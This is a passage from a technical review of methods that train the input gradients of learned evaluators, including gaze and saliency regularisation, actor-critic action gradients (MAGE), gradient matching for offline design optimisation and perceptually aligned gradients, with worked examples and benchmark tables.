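In the normal games, GABRIL did no better than OREO, which uses no human data. It did better in the confounded games, where gaze should help, and this is stronger evidence that the content of the maps matters than an overall gain would be. In the driving simulator, it improved on ordinary imitation by a little over 8% on both familiar and new routes. A comparison with a scrambled-gaze version would have been a stronger test.

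Banayeeanzade and colleagues also prove that a policy ignores confounders if the expert's gaze ignores them and the network's internal representation can be recovered exactly from its gaze map. They acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice. Experts get distracted, and a representation that contained only gaze would omit much of what the policy needs to choose an action.

In 2026 this approach spread to vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. *GazeAct* (2026) uses a KL divergence to train such a model's attention to match the gaze of human operators, and needs no gaze data after training. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) generates artificial gaze with another network, and reports that the model performs tasks better and that its attention overlaps more with the gaze.

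Other projects change the source of the maps. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026), people mark the relevant objects in the first frame of a video, software extends the marks to the remaining frames, and a separate network learns to predict them. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) obtains its maps from a vision-language model because human annotation is expensive and prone to error. This avoids the cost of annotation, but the maps can be no better than the model's predictions of what matters.

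Reinforcement learning can use a saliency map as a reward. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) gives a model that answers questions about images a reward for correct answers and an extra one based on its attention, without using human attention maps. The extra reward uses only two attention heads (the small units that distribute attention within a layer), chosen because their saliency rewards correlated best with accuracy.

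The gaze regularisers and this reward act on attention or activations, so none of them trains the input gradient directly. Selvaraju and colleagues' failed attention experiment shows how much that can matter. Fel and colleagues found that the gradient can also improve without attention improving. Harmonization more than doubled the agreement between their vision transformer's gradient and the ClickMe maps. When they traced attention through the model's layers, however, its correlation with the same maps was 0.39 before harmonization and 0.38 after. Better-placed attention is therefore weak evidence about the gradient that an optimiser would follow.

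### Sign and direction

A saliency map made from the absolute values of the gradient is the same for a score E and for −E. So even if the map matches a human one perfectly, gradient ascent on E may move every important pixel in the wrong direction.

| Method | What training compares with the human map | Uses the score's gradient | Keeps the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClickMe attention training | length of the attention vector at each location | no | no |
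| GABRIL | average absolute activation | no | no |
| *GazeAct* | attention weights | no | no |
| HINT | sum of a region's derivatives | yes | partly |
| Harmonization | standardised saliency map | yes | partly |

The published harmonization formula uses the signed gradient, with no absolute value. Reversing the example map (8, 2, 2, 0) to (−8, −2, −2, 0) changes its standardised positive part from (1.67, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0.33, 0.33, 1), so the loss distinguishes the two. But subtracting the same number from every entry has no effect on the loss. Subtracting 9 gives the gradient (−1, −7, −7, −9), which still matches the human map perfectly. If the true gradient were (8, 2, 2, 0), its dot product with this shifted gradient would be −36, and a step along the shifted gradient would lower the intended objective. Ranking losses have the same weakness. For example, HINT's loss is the same for importances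 of −1, −2 and −3 as for 3, 2 and 1.

Keeping the sign also creates a difficulty, because the human map has no signs to compare it with. For example, people click on a dog's black nose because it helps them recognise the animal. Making the nose darker might well raise a correct "dog" score, in which case the right derivative with respect to brightness would be negative. The signed formula instead favours a large positive derivative wherever people clicked. Taking absolute values would remove this mistaken pressure, but would leave the sign to be determined by the rest of the training.

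The classification loss rules out a classifier with every score reversed, because it would get nearly everything wrong. It constrains the signs of the derivatives at individual pixels much less, because a score can be accurate at every training image while many of its derivatives have the wrong sign. Clicks and gaze can't provide a signed target, but people could provide one by saying which changes would improve an image.

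### Matching maps without matching reliance

A second objection is that training can alter a saliency map while barely changing what the network does. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) demonstrates this by fine-tuning a network with an extra loss that moves its saliency map somewhere misleading. In one experiment, the network kept both its accuracy and its resistance to hostile inputs. Harmonization also combines a task loss that preserves the answers with a second loss that shapes the map, and differs only in the map it targets. If this method can produce a false map with little effect on the answers, a human-looking map does not prove that the network relies on the same features as humans.

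*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) gives an especially simple way to change the gradients of a classifier's class scores without changing its predictions. Classifiers usually convert these scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same function c(x) to every score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, but adds the gradient of c to each score's gradient. To give the first class's score E₁ the gradient a everywhere, we can choose c(x) = a·x − E₁(x), which turns that score into a·x.

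Computing the maps from the probabilities closes this loophole. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered an image classifier in a similar way and found that maps computed before the softmax were badly distorted, while those computed after it did not change. An evaluator that outputs a single score has little room to change its gradient without changing its predictions. If a reward model learns from choices between pairs of images, adding the same constant to every score changes neither its predicted choices nor its gradient, and adding a function that varies between images would change the predicted choices.

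A single score does have a more general kind of freedom. Realistic inputs lie near a data manifold, a thin region of the space of possible inputs, and training data give little information about how the score should change in directions that leave it. Suppose every training example has x₂ = 0. The scores x₁ and x₁ − 5x₂ are then equal on all the data, though their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, −5). *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that this freedom makes common explanation methods easy to manipulate. It proposes projecting the gradient onto the directions that stay within the manifold, which gives (1, 0) for both scores. For large image datasets, estimating those directions is difficult and takes a lot of computation.

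Defenders of map-matching can test directly what a network relies on by changing its input. The 2019 manipulation study removed pixels in order of supposed importance and measured how quickly the prediction deteriorated, to check whether altering its networks had also changed how they made predictions. Fel and colleagues ran a related experiment in which 199 people and the networks had to recognise animals from images showing between 1% and 100% of their important features. As more of the features were shown, the harmonized transformer's accuracy improved in a more human-like way than the ordinary transformer's, although the loss did not train for this. The revealed regions came from a predecessor of ClickMe and strongly resemble the training maps, which favoured the harmonized network, but the result does show that harmonization changed the network's behaviour as well as its map.

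The gradient (1, −5) misrepresents what the network relies on within the data, but an optimiser using gradient ascent would still follow it, and the first step would take the input off the manifold. Projection corrects the explanation without changing the score. It would protect the optimiser only if the optimiser followed the projected gradient, which would require a new estimate of the manifold's directions at each step.

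## Training the gradient towards a computed target

Clicks and gaze do not determine the sign of the gradient, but in some settings a computer can calculate it. For example, it can use a model of how a robot moves to find how pushing slightly harder would change the reward, or use the measured scores of two designs to find the average slope between them.

### The deterministic policy gradient

Suppose an actor with weights θ chooses the action a = π(s) in state s. Let J(s) be the matrix of derivatives of that action with respect to θ. Let Q(s, a) be the true total reward, discounted by γ per step, that follows if the robot takes action a now and lets the actor choose every later action. Write h(s) for the gradient of Q with respect to the action, at the action the actor chooses. The deterministic policy gradient theorem, which Silver and colleagues published in 2014, gives the gradient of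 the actor's performance as

1/(1 − γ) × average over visited states of J(s)ᵀh(s).

The average gives less weight to states that the robot reaches later. Changing the actor also changes which states the robot visits, but the formula needs no separate derivative for this because Q already includes the rewards that follow from each action.

Nobody knows h, so practical algorithms use the critic's action gradient g instead. Silver and colleagues proved that this substitution causes no error if the critic is compatible with the actor. A compatible critic has an action gradient of the form g(s) = J(s)ω, as Saglam and Kalogerias (2024), in *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms*, write it, with one entry in ω for every weight of the actor. In addition, ω must minimise the average squared distance between g and h. At that minimum, the derivative with respect to ω is zero:

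average of J(s)ᵀ(g(s) − h(s)) = 0.

The averages of Jᵀg and Jᵀh are therefore equal, and the actor's training gradient is exactly right.

The critic's gradient can still be wrong in every state. For example, an actor might have one weight and produce the same action everywhere, so that J = 1. A compatible g must then have the same value in every state. If h is 3 in one state and −1 in another, and the robot visits both equally often, the best fit is g = 1. This is wrong in both states and has the wrong sign in the second, but it equals the average of h.

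Saglam and Kalogerias point out that neural-network critics break the compatibility condition because their gradients are not linear in their weights. Fitting ω would also require h, the missing quantity.

### Why fitting returns does not fit action gradients

Most critics learn from the temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γQ̂(s′, π(s′)) − Q̂(s, a),

where Q̂ is the critic, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The error compares the critic's prediction with the reward it received plus its own prediction one step later. Training on δ improves the values, and accurate values do not guarantee an accurate gradient.

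Critics have an additional difficulty because a deterministic actor produces only one action in each state. Suppose the actor always chooses a = 2s, and the total reward always equals a. The critics a, 2s and 4s − a all fit every record, but their action gradients are 1, 0 and −1. The records contain no cases where the action changed while the state stayed the same. Robots usually add random noise to their actions during training, which supplies some of these cases, but only close to the actor's choices.

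*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured the quality of the gradients in two widely used algorithms, PPO and TRPO. These algorithms estimate the gradient with respect to the policy's weights from sampled actions and the rewards that followed. The measurements therefore do not concern a critic's action gradient, but they do show how much an agent can learn from a poor gradient.

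Standard versions of both algorithms use about 2,000 pairs of states and actions for each update. On a simulated walking humanoid, the researchers approximated the true gradient with ten million pairs and used cosine similarity to compare it with estimates from the usual sample size. The estimates matched it poorly, especially later in training and on harder tasks. Some cosines were zero or negative, yet the agents kept improving.

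They also examined the value network, which predicts the total reward from each state and is used to reduce noise in the gradient. Its training targets are built partly from its own earlier predictions. On a walking task, it predicted these targets accurately on new data, but its predictions differed from the true values by about 50%. A value function fitted to five million pairs reduced the noise much more than the ordinary value network did. The ordinary network was still useful, since agents trained without one earned almost ten times less reward.

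Later in training, steps that raised the objective TRPO and PPO maximise often lowered the true reward. Using far more data largely fixed this for TRPO but not for PPO, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain PPO's problem. The difference matters for critics because independent sampling errors partly cancel over many updates, while a critic with the wrong gradient at some state repeats the same error at every visit until training corrects it.

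### MAGE and the gradient of the temporal-difference error

D'Oro and Jaśkowski train the critic's action gradient directly, in a method called MAGE (Model-based Action-Gradient-Estimator Policy Optimization). They justify it with their bound on the error in the actor's training gradient, which in full is

error ≤ L/(1 − γ) × average length of g − h,

where L limits how fast the action changes with the actor's weights. The bound adds up the lengths of the errors, so it ignores cancellation between states. In the example of the one-weight actor, the errors are −2 and 2. Their average length is 2, although the training gradient is exactly right. Reducing the average length is therefore a safe way to improve the actor's gradient but not always a necessary one.

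MAGE needs a substitute for h, which it gets by differentiating the temporal-difference error:

1. Take a state from stored experience and compute the actor's action.
2. Predict the next state with a dynamics model, a network trained on the robot's recorded movements.
3. Compute δ, using a frozen copy of the critic for the value of the next state.
4. Differentiate δ with respect to the action, including the action's effect on the next state.
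5. Adjust the critic's weights by double backpropagation to make this derivative shorter.

The derivative is zero when the critic's action gradient equals

∂r/∂a + γ × (∂s′/∂a) × (derivative of Q̂(s′, π(s′)) with respect to s′).

The sign of the gradient target determines whether the actor should increase or decrease its action. Suppose an action a moves a robot from position s to s + a and uses a² of energy, with a reward of −a² and a discount factor γ = 0.9. At a = −0.5, the derivative of the reward is 1, because increasing a towards zero saves energy. If the predicted value falls by 3 for each unit increase in the next position, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 1 × (−3) = −1.7. A critic with an action gradient of 0.4 would lead the actor to increase a when it should decrease it, and MAGE trains that gradient towards −1.7.

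The target depends on the critic's own gradient at the next state, so errors in that gradient carry into the target. It also depends on the derivative of the dynamics model, which can be inaccurate for the same reason as an ordinary critic's gradient, since the model learned from recorded states rather than recorded derivatives. D'Oro and Jaśkowski use eight networks together to limit the model's errors. On a task in which a robot arm pushes an object, two smaller networks did not reduce the reward, but a single shallow one reduced it noticeably.

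### The failure of the gradient loss alone

Training on the gradient loss alone did not work. On Pendulum, a task in which a motor swings up a rod, the critic's action gradient quickly shrank to almost zero in every state. The researchers do not know the cause, but it was not the dynamics model, which they had replaced with the true equations of motion.

The form of the loss suggests a weakness, because it trains only how the critic's score changes with the action, while the target also depends on how the predicted value changes with the state. Suppose the reward is −s² and an action moves the robot to s + a, so that moving towards zero increases future reward. A critic that gives every state and action the same score has an action gradient of zero. Its target is also zero, because the immediate reward doesn't depend on the action and the predicted value doesn't depend on the next state.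 The gradient loss is therefore zero, even though the critic can't identify which actions are better. More generally, adding any function of the state to the critic leaves its action gradient unchanged but can change the target.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski's remedy is to add the ordinary error in value, giving the loss

‖∇<sub>a</sub>δ‖ + λ|δ|,

with λ = 0.2 in the main experiments. A flat critic now has a high loss, because it predicts the same total reward from good and bad states. On a running task called HalfCheetah, all four values of λ they tried learned faster than a critic trained on values alone.

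### Gradient error and control performance

To test how well the critic predicts the action gradient, the researchers fixed a random actor on Pendulum and trained only its critic, again with the true equations of motion. They computed the true gradient by differentiating the total reward through the whole simulation. MAGE's error fell steadily over four runs, while the critic trained on values completely failed to predict the gradient.

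This is unusually direct evidence that gradient targets work. However, the reported error was the length of the difference between the two gradients, which combines errors in slope and direction. The Pendulum has only one action, the torque of its motor, so the direction of its gradient is just a sign, and the reported error does not show how often that sign was right. The test also did not include the errors of a learned dynamics model.

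The control experiments did use a learned model. The closest comparison is with Dyna-TD3, which is the same as MAGE except that its critic learns from values. Over five runs on each task, MAGE learned at least as fast in the first 100,000 steps as Dyna-TD3 and two versions of TD3 with no dynamics model. MAGE was given the formula for the reward in these runs, but learning the reward from data instead made little difference.

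The advantage is less clear after long training. On HalfCheetah, MAGE reached a best average reward of 9,661 and Dyna-TD3 reached 8,373, each after three million steps, with standard deviations of about 2,800 and 1,900 over five trials. Plain TD3 reached 9,637 after ten million steps. MAGE needed fewer steps than TD3 but did not clearly reach a better final policy, and it took roughly twice as long to train as Dyna-TD3.

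Critics trained on values can still produce reasonable policies, which is surprising if their gradients are as bad as the Pendulum test suggests. D'Oro and Jaśkowski connect this with the findings of Ilyas and colleagues. This may be partly because errors cancel across states, as they do for a compatible critic, but neither group tested that explanation.

### Other sources of an action gradient

GProp (Balduzzi and Ghifary, 2015) was an earlier attempt to learn accurate action gradients without a dynamics model. It adds noise to the actions, estimates the gradient from the effects, and trains a second network, the deviator, to output that gradient. D'Oro and Jaśkowski prefer to differentiate a single score, citing work outside reinforcement learning in which this was more effective than training a network to output gradients. A network that outputs gradients directly can also produce vectors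 that are not the gradient of any score. For example, it could output (−x₂, x₁) at each point (x₁, x₂), and an optimiser taking tiny steps along these vectors would circle the origin forever.

Sobolev training, which Czarnecki and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies when the true derivatives are available. For an evaluator E and an intended objective V, its simplest loss is

(E − V)² + ‖∇E − ∇V‖².

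Sobolev training fits a model to a function's value and gradient together, so with 100 features each example supplies 101 numbers instead of one. This method suits a simulator that can compute its own derivatives but is too slow for an optimiser to call at every step. MAGE also fits both a value and a gradient, but it must estimate its targets.

Saglam and Kalogerias leave the critic's training alone and change how the actor uses it. Their method compares the critic's values at the chosen action and at a randomly shifted one, and computes

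[(Q̂(s, a + σu) − Q̂(s, a))/σ] u,

where u is a vector of standard normal noise and σ sets the size of the shift. The average over many draws of u equals the gradient of a blurred critic, in which each score is an average over nearby actions. The actor then follows this estimate instead of the critic's exact derivative. The method needs no dynamics model, second network or double backpropagation.

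On the earlier wavy score, 0.3x + 0.01 sin(70x), blurring with σ = 0.1 removes the waves almost completely and leaves a derivative of 0.3 to many decimal places. The estimate from a single draw is noisy, though, and with many action components it points in a mostly irrelevant direction, so the method has to average over draws.

The choice of σ involves a trade-off. If the critic's typical error at the shifted actions is ε and the true value has curvature bound G, Saglam and Kalogerias bound the error in the actor's training gradient by

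(B√p/(1 − γ)) × (ε/σ + Gσ),

where p is the number of action components and B limits how fast the action changes with the actor's weights. A small σ magnifies errors in value, and a large one blurs real changes in the gradient. The best choice, σ = √(ε/G), reduces the bracket to 2√(εG). This has the same form as the earlier bound for accurate values with limited curvature, but here only the true value needs a curvature bound. The critic itself can be as jagged as a ReLU network.

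The guarantee is weak in practice. With ε = 0.001, G = 1, p = 17 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 26B. The proof also requires the critic to be accurate at the shifted actions, which the robot may rarely have tried. Even so, Saglam and Kalogerias report that their method matched leading algorithms on simulated control tasks and often beat them.

### Gradient matching between scored designs

In offline design optimisation, engineers have a fixed set of past designs with measured scores, such as DNA sequences scored by how strongly a protein binds to them. They fit a surrogate model to these data and use gradient ascent on it to propose better designs, without running new experiments during the search. There is no dynamics model to differentiate, so the target for the gradient has to come from the scores.

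Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, first prove why the gradient matters. Compare m steps of gradient ascent on the surrogate E with m steps on the intended objective V, from the same start and with the same step size η. If V has slope bound L and curvature bound β, the final values of V differ by at most

mηL(1 + ηβ)<sup>m−1</sup> × largest length of ∇E − ∇V.

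With 100 steps of size 0.01, L = 1 and β = 1, a gradient error of 0.1 can worsen the result by at most 0.27. Increasing β to 10 raises this limit to about 1,250. The paper is right that the bound stops growing with m if η is at most 1/m, but the remaining constant grows exponentially with β.

Their method, MATCH-OPT, uses the fundamental theorem for line integrals. For two designs x and x′, with Δ = x′ − x,

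V(x′) − V(x) = Δ · ∫₀¹ ∇V(x + tΔ) dt.

In words, adding up the slope of V along the line from one design to the other gives the difference in their measured values. Hoang and colleagues put the surrogate's gradient into the integral and penalise the squared mismatch:

(V(x′) − V(x) − Δ · ∫₀¹ ∇E(x + tΔ) dt)².

The method approximates the integral by dividing the line into five equal intervals and using the surrogate's gradient at the ends of each. To choose pairs, it sorts the designs into bins by score and picks one from each bin, which gives a path of increasing scores. The training loss uses neighbouring designs along such paths and adds the ordinary squared error in value.

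### What the line integral adds to regression

The integral of a surrogate's gradient along a line is just the difference between its values at the two ends. If e = E − V is the error in value, the exact gradient-matching loss is therefore

(e(x′) − e(x))².

The pairwise loss contains no information about the gradient that is absent from the values. Averaged over independently drawn pairs of designs, it equals twice the variance of the prediction error e. Ordinary regression minimises the variance of e plus the square of its mean. Apart from the factor of two, the losses therefore differ only in how they treat a constant error, which does not affect the gradient and which a network can remove by adjusting its final bias.

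Hoang and colleagues argue that matching gradients is preferable to regression, because regression does not determine the gradient when several surrogates fit the values equally well. This argument fails if the integral is exact, because surrogates with the same values at the data then also have the same gradient-matching loss. Their method differs from regression because it approximates the integral and does not choose its pairs at random.

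The five-interval approximation can detect waves that the exact integral misses. Suppose V = 0.3x, the surrogate is 0.3x + 0.01 sin(70x), and the designs are at x = 0 and x = 1. The true difference is 0.3 and the surrogate's is 0.308, so the exact loss is only 0.00006. The approximate integral is 0.362, because the six points where it samples the gradient happen to include more steep places than shallow ones. This raises the loss to 0.0039, about 64 times as large. Combined with the value term, the approximation penalises a surrogate whose gradients between the designs are inconsistent with its values at the ends. A finer approximation would lose this effect. Hoang and colleagues found that five intervals worked best, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

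The choice of pairs matters because the loss ignores any error that both designs share. Consider two designs 0.1 apart.

| Surrogate | Errors in value | Average absolute error | Error in the difference | Error in average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |

B has the lower regression loss, but A is better for gradient ascent between these designs. A loss on the differences between nearby designs focuses training on reducing errors that change quickly from one design to the next, which are the errors that distort the gradient.

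*Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization* (Momeni, Uhlich and colleagues, 2025) builds its method on this idea. It writes the line-integral loss as a difference of values, which avoids double backpropagation, and applies it to each data point and its nearest neighbours. The paper shows that, for close neighbours, the loss approximates the difference between the surrogate's gradient and the true one along the line joining the points. On a simulated network of oscillators, it compares the surrogate's gradients with exact ones by cosine and relative error, and finds that the method improves on ordinary regression when it uses a suitable number of neighbours.

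The better gradients also improved optimisation. After 200 steps on the oscillator task, the remaining cost was 0.131 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.081 with the neighbour-trained surrogate and 0.048 with exact gradients, so the new loss closed about 60% of the gap between the ordinary surrogate and exact gradients. On an amplifier design task, where a higher score is better, the new loss raised the score from 8.9 to 9.6. Momeni and colleagues evaluated the real system at every step and used the surrogate only for its gradient, so their results do not show how well the surrogate would work if the optimiser could make no new measurements.

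However a method chooses its pairs, each pair constrains the gradient only along the line between its two designs. If the designs differ only in their first feature, the loss does not constrain the derivative with respect to the second. Determining the whole gradient at a design with 60 features requires neighbours in 60 independent directions, all close enough for the gradient to stay nearly constant over those distances.

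### Results on design benchmarks

Hoang and colleagues tested gradients on an artificial function of four variables, training on points from a standard normal distribution. Gradient matching and regression did equally well on new points from the same distribution. Gradient matching did better on points from narrower distributions, which they describe as further from the training data. But a narrower distribution with the same centre places its points closer to the middle of the training data, so this result is evidence of better gradients there, not far away.

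They then compared MATCH-OPT with nine other methods on six tasks from the standard Design-Bench collection. Each method proposed 128 designs. The table shows the scores of the best and median designs, averaged over four runs. Scores are scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores in a larger hidden dataset.

| Task | Plain gradient ascent, best | Gradient matching, best | Plain gradient ascent, median | Gradient matching, median |
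|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (robot body) | 0.271 | 0.931 | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| D'Kitty (robot body) | 0.895 | 0.957 | 0.742 | 0.887 |
| Hopper (robot controller) | 0.780 | 1.572 | 0.089 | 0.393 |
| Superconductor | 0.699 | 0.732 | 0.641 | 0.439 |
| TF-Bind-8 (DNA) | 0.954 | 0.977 | 0.510 | 0.594 |
| TF-Bind-10 (DNA) | 0.966 | 0.924 | 0.794 | 0.720 |

Gradient matching beat plain gradient ascent on five tasks when judged by the best design and on four when judged by the median. Among all ten methods, it came first on only one task by the best design, but it had the best average rank, 2.8. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that doesn't use gradients, was second at 3.7. The large improvement on Ant is partly due to how badly plain gradient ascent does there, since CMA-ES scored 0.974 on that task.

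Removing the value term lowered the best score on four tasks and raised it on two, but nothing collapsed as it had in MAGE. A flat surrogate cannot satisfy this loss, because the loss uses measured differences in score as targets rather than the model's own predictions. No experiment isolates the effect of the line integral by training on the same pairs with the exact difference of values in place of the five-interval approximation.

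Gradient matching loses its advantage when there is little data. In *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave each method only the lowest-scoring 1% of the designs. Gradient matching had an average rank of 6.9 out of 10 over six tasks, behind plain gradient ascent at 5.2. On TF-Bind-8, gradient matching scored 0.438, compared with 0.782 for plain gradient ascent.

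OptBias improves on gradient matching by generating additional targets. It fits many smooth functions to the few real data points, using Gaussian processes with different settings, and follows each function uphill and downhill from the data to produce paths of rising scores. It then trains the surrogate on these paths with gradient matching, using meta-learning to look for weights that can adapt to any one of the functions in a single step. A final round of gradient matching adapts the surrogate to the real data.

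OptBias had an average rank of 1.3 and scored 0.945 on TF-Bind-8. When Fadhel and colleagues replaced its meta-learning with ordinary training on all the synthetic functions at once, four of the six tasks gave the same scores, to three decimal places, as gradient matching with no synthetic data. How the surrogate learned from the extra targets on the synthetic paths therefore mattered at least as much as having them. Away from the real data, those targets depend on the assumption that the objective resembles a smooth Gaussian process.

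### Penalising the gradient in the weights

*Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proposes IGNITE, which penalises the gradient of the surrogate's average prediction with respect to the network's weights, rather than with respect to the input as a slope limit would. It aims to find weights that could change slightly without much effect on the predictions.

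The difference is clearest for a linear surrogate w·x. Its gradient with respect to the input is w. The gradient of its average prediction with respect to the weights is the average design in the data, whatever w is. IGNITE's penalty would therefore be constant and change neither the slope nor the ascent direction. In a deeper network, it could affect both, but only indirectly.

IGNITE and gradient matching share four benchmark tasks. Their raw scores are not comparable, because plain gradient ascent scored 0.966 on TF-Bind-10 in one paper and 0.651 in the other. The table therefore shows how much each method improved the best design's score over plain gradient ascent in its own paper.

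| Task | Gradient matching | IGNITE |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | +0.660 | +0.017 |
| D'Kitty | +0.062 | +0.005 |
| TF-Bind-8 | +0.023 | +0.005 |
| TF-Bind-10 | −0.042 | +0.002 |

On Ant and the two DNA tasks, IGNITE's gains are smaller than the spread between runs. Its advantage is that it can be added to almost any surrogate method. Dao and colleagues combined it with 11 methods on these tasks. Performance improved in 35 of 44 cases, by about two percentage points on average, and fell slightly in four.

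Another approach corrects the steps and leaves the surrogate unchanged. *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Policy-Guided Gradient Search* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to choose a separate step size for each feature. This can change the path's direction even when the surrogate's gradient stays the same, because it shortens the movement along some features more than others.

### Edits that supply the direction

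Gradient matching uses whatever pairs the data contain, and many features may change at once. A counterfactual pair is more informative. It consists of an example and a minimally edited copy with a different correct answer, such as a film review in which someone has changed only the words that made it negative. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, use the edit itself as a gradient target. If Δ leads from the lower-scoring example to the higher-scoring one, and g is the score's input gradient, the extra loss is

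1 − cos(angle between g and Δ).

The loss is 0 when the gradient points along the edit and 2 when it points in exactly the opposite direction. Multiplying the score by a positive constant doesn't change the loss, so the network can't lower it by flattening the score, whereas it can lower a mask penalty that way. Text has no pixels to differentiate with respect to, so the gradient and the edit are vectors in the space of numbers that represents the words.

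The cosine loss is stricter than gradient matching. Suppose the intended objective has gradient h = (2, 1), and an edit raises the first feature by 1, so the measured difference is 2. The gradient g = (2, −5) satisfies the line-integral condition exactly, but its dot product with h is −1, so a step along g lowers the objective. The cosine loss pulls g towards the direction (1, 0), which is about 27° from h. This treats features the editor left unchanged as irrelevant, which is wrong for the second feature here but much less harmful than leaving its derivative unconstrained.

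If a small movement along the edit raises the intended objective, the angle between Δ and h is less than 90°, so following a gradient that points exactly along Δ also raises the objective to first order. A large edit may not meet this condition. For example, replacing a cat with a dog changes the correct label, but images in the first tenth of the straight path between the two pictures are faint blends that may look like neither animal.

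Editors can also disagree. If one editor improves an example by raising its first feature and another by raising its second, the targets are (1, 0) and (0, 1). No gradient can match both, and the best compromise is 45° from each. The direction the network learns then depends partly on which edits people happened to make.

Teney and colleagues applied the method to answering questions about images, classifying images, analyzing sentiment and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They reported better performance on test data that differed from the training data. As with HINT's random maps, better accuracy alone does not show that the gradient became more correct. Ordinary preference data would give much poorer targets, because two images generated from the same prompt usually differ in almost every pixel, and most of those differences have nothing to do with the person's choice.

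## How limiting slope can also turn the gradient

A slope limit alone doesn't rule out any gradient direction, because scaling down an evaluator can bring it within the limit without changing where its gradient points. But an evaluator must also fit its training data, and the two requirements together can change the gradient's direction. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers trained to resist small changes in their input.

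### Gradients that people can recognise

If we repeatedly change a photograph's pixels to raise an ordinary classifier's "dog" score, the result looks like the original photograph with grainy noise added. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues reported that gradients look far more meaningful to people after adversarial training, which searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the classifier's loss and trains the classifier on the changed image. Santurkar and colleagues soon generated recognisable pictures by following the gradient of such a classifier, which had only learned to label images. Researchers now call gradients that look meaningful to people "perceptually aligned gradients".

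In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) tested whether the effect requires adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's scores over many copies of an image, each with different random noise. Their network had been trained on ImageNet photographs with added noise. They started from a random photograph, picked a random target class and took 300 gradient steps towards it, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The smoothed network produced images that resembled the target class, as an adversarially trained network did, whereas an ordinary network produced noise. The smoothed network's images often lacked overall coherence. One picture of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes. As smoothing increased, the images tended to change from scattered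 features of the class to a single object.

Randomised smoothing limits the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) to 1/σ, where p is the smoothed probability of a class, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on a standard bell curve. In the main experiments σ is 0.5, so the limit is 2. Because Φ⁻¹ is increasing, Φ⁻¹(p) has the same ascent direction as p.

However, Kaur and colleagues mostly followed the gradient of the class scores averaged before the softmax, which this bound does not cover. The resulting images resembled the target class better than those made by following the smoothed probability, so the bound can't be the whole explanation. Averaging also cancels the parts of a gradient that change sign between nearby images, and training on noisy images may matter too. The researchers judged the images by eye, so the experiment doesn't measure directional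 error.

### Splitting the gradient at the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation based on the data manifold. At any realistic input x, the evaluator's gradient g is the sum of a part g<sub>on</sub> that points along the manifold and a part g<sub>off</sub> perpendicular to it. Srinivas et al. define two properties, each with a limit ρ between 0 and 1.

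The gradient is on-manifold aligned if

‖g<sub>off</sub>‖² / ‖g‖² ≤ ρ.

The evaluator E is off-manifold robust if

average of (E(x + u<sub>off</sub>) − E(x))² / average of (E(x + u) − E(x))² ≤ ρ,

where u is random noise of equal strength in every direction and u<sub>off</sub> is the part of it that points out of the manifold.

They prove that the two properties are equivalent when the noise is very small. For small u, the score changes by g·u. If each component of the noise has variance σ², the average of (g·u)² is σ²‖g‖², and the average of (g·u<sub>off</sub>)² is σ²‖g<sub>off</sub>‖². Dividing one average by the other cancels σ² and leaves the first ratio.

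That ratio is also the squared sine of the angle between the gradient and the manifold. In the earlier example, where x₂ is always 0 in the training data, the score x₁ − 5x₂ has gradient (1, −5), so the ratio is 25/26, or 0.96, and the angle is 79°. A ratio of 0.1 would mean an angle of 18°.

The theorem doesn't say that limiting slope makes an evaluator off-manifold robust. Slope penalties, adversarial training and added noise all treat every direction alike. Srinivas and colleagues argue that they have an uneven effect because the classification loss treats directions differently. The squared slope is the sum of the two squared parts, so the training loss is

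data-fitting loss + λ‖g<sub>on</sub>‖² + λ‖g<sub>off</sub>‖².

Reducing g<sub>on</sub> makes it harder to fit the training examples, which differ from one another along the manifold. Reducing g<sub>off</sub> has no such cost.

A linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ makes this concrete. Let the correct value be x₁, with an average square of 1, and let x₂ be 0 throughout the data. Under squared error, the loss is

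(w₁ − 1)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²).

Without the penalty, no training example affects w₂, so it stays at its starting value, say −5. With λ = 0.01, training gives w₁ = 0.99 and w₂ = 0. The penalty reduces the fitted weight w₁ by only 1% but turns the gradient by 79°. In any linear model trained with a squared-slope penalty, the final weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs, so they have no component perpendicular to all of those inputs.

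In a deep network, the same weights affect both parts of the gradient, so reducing one part may change the other. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for this case.

### What the turn guarantees

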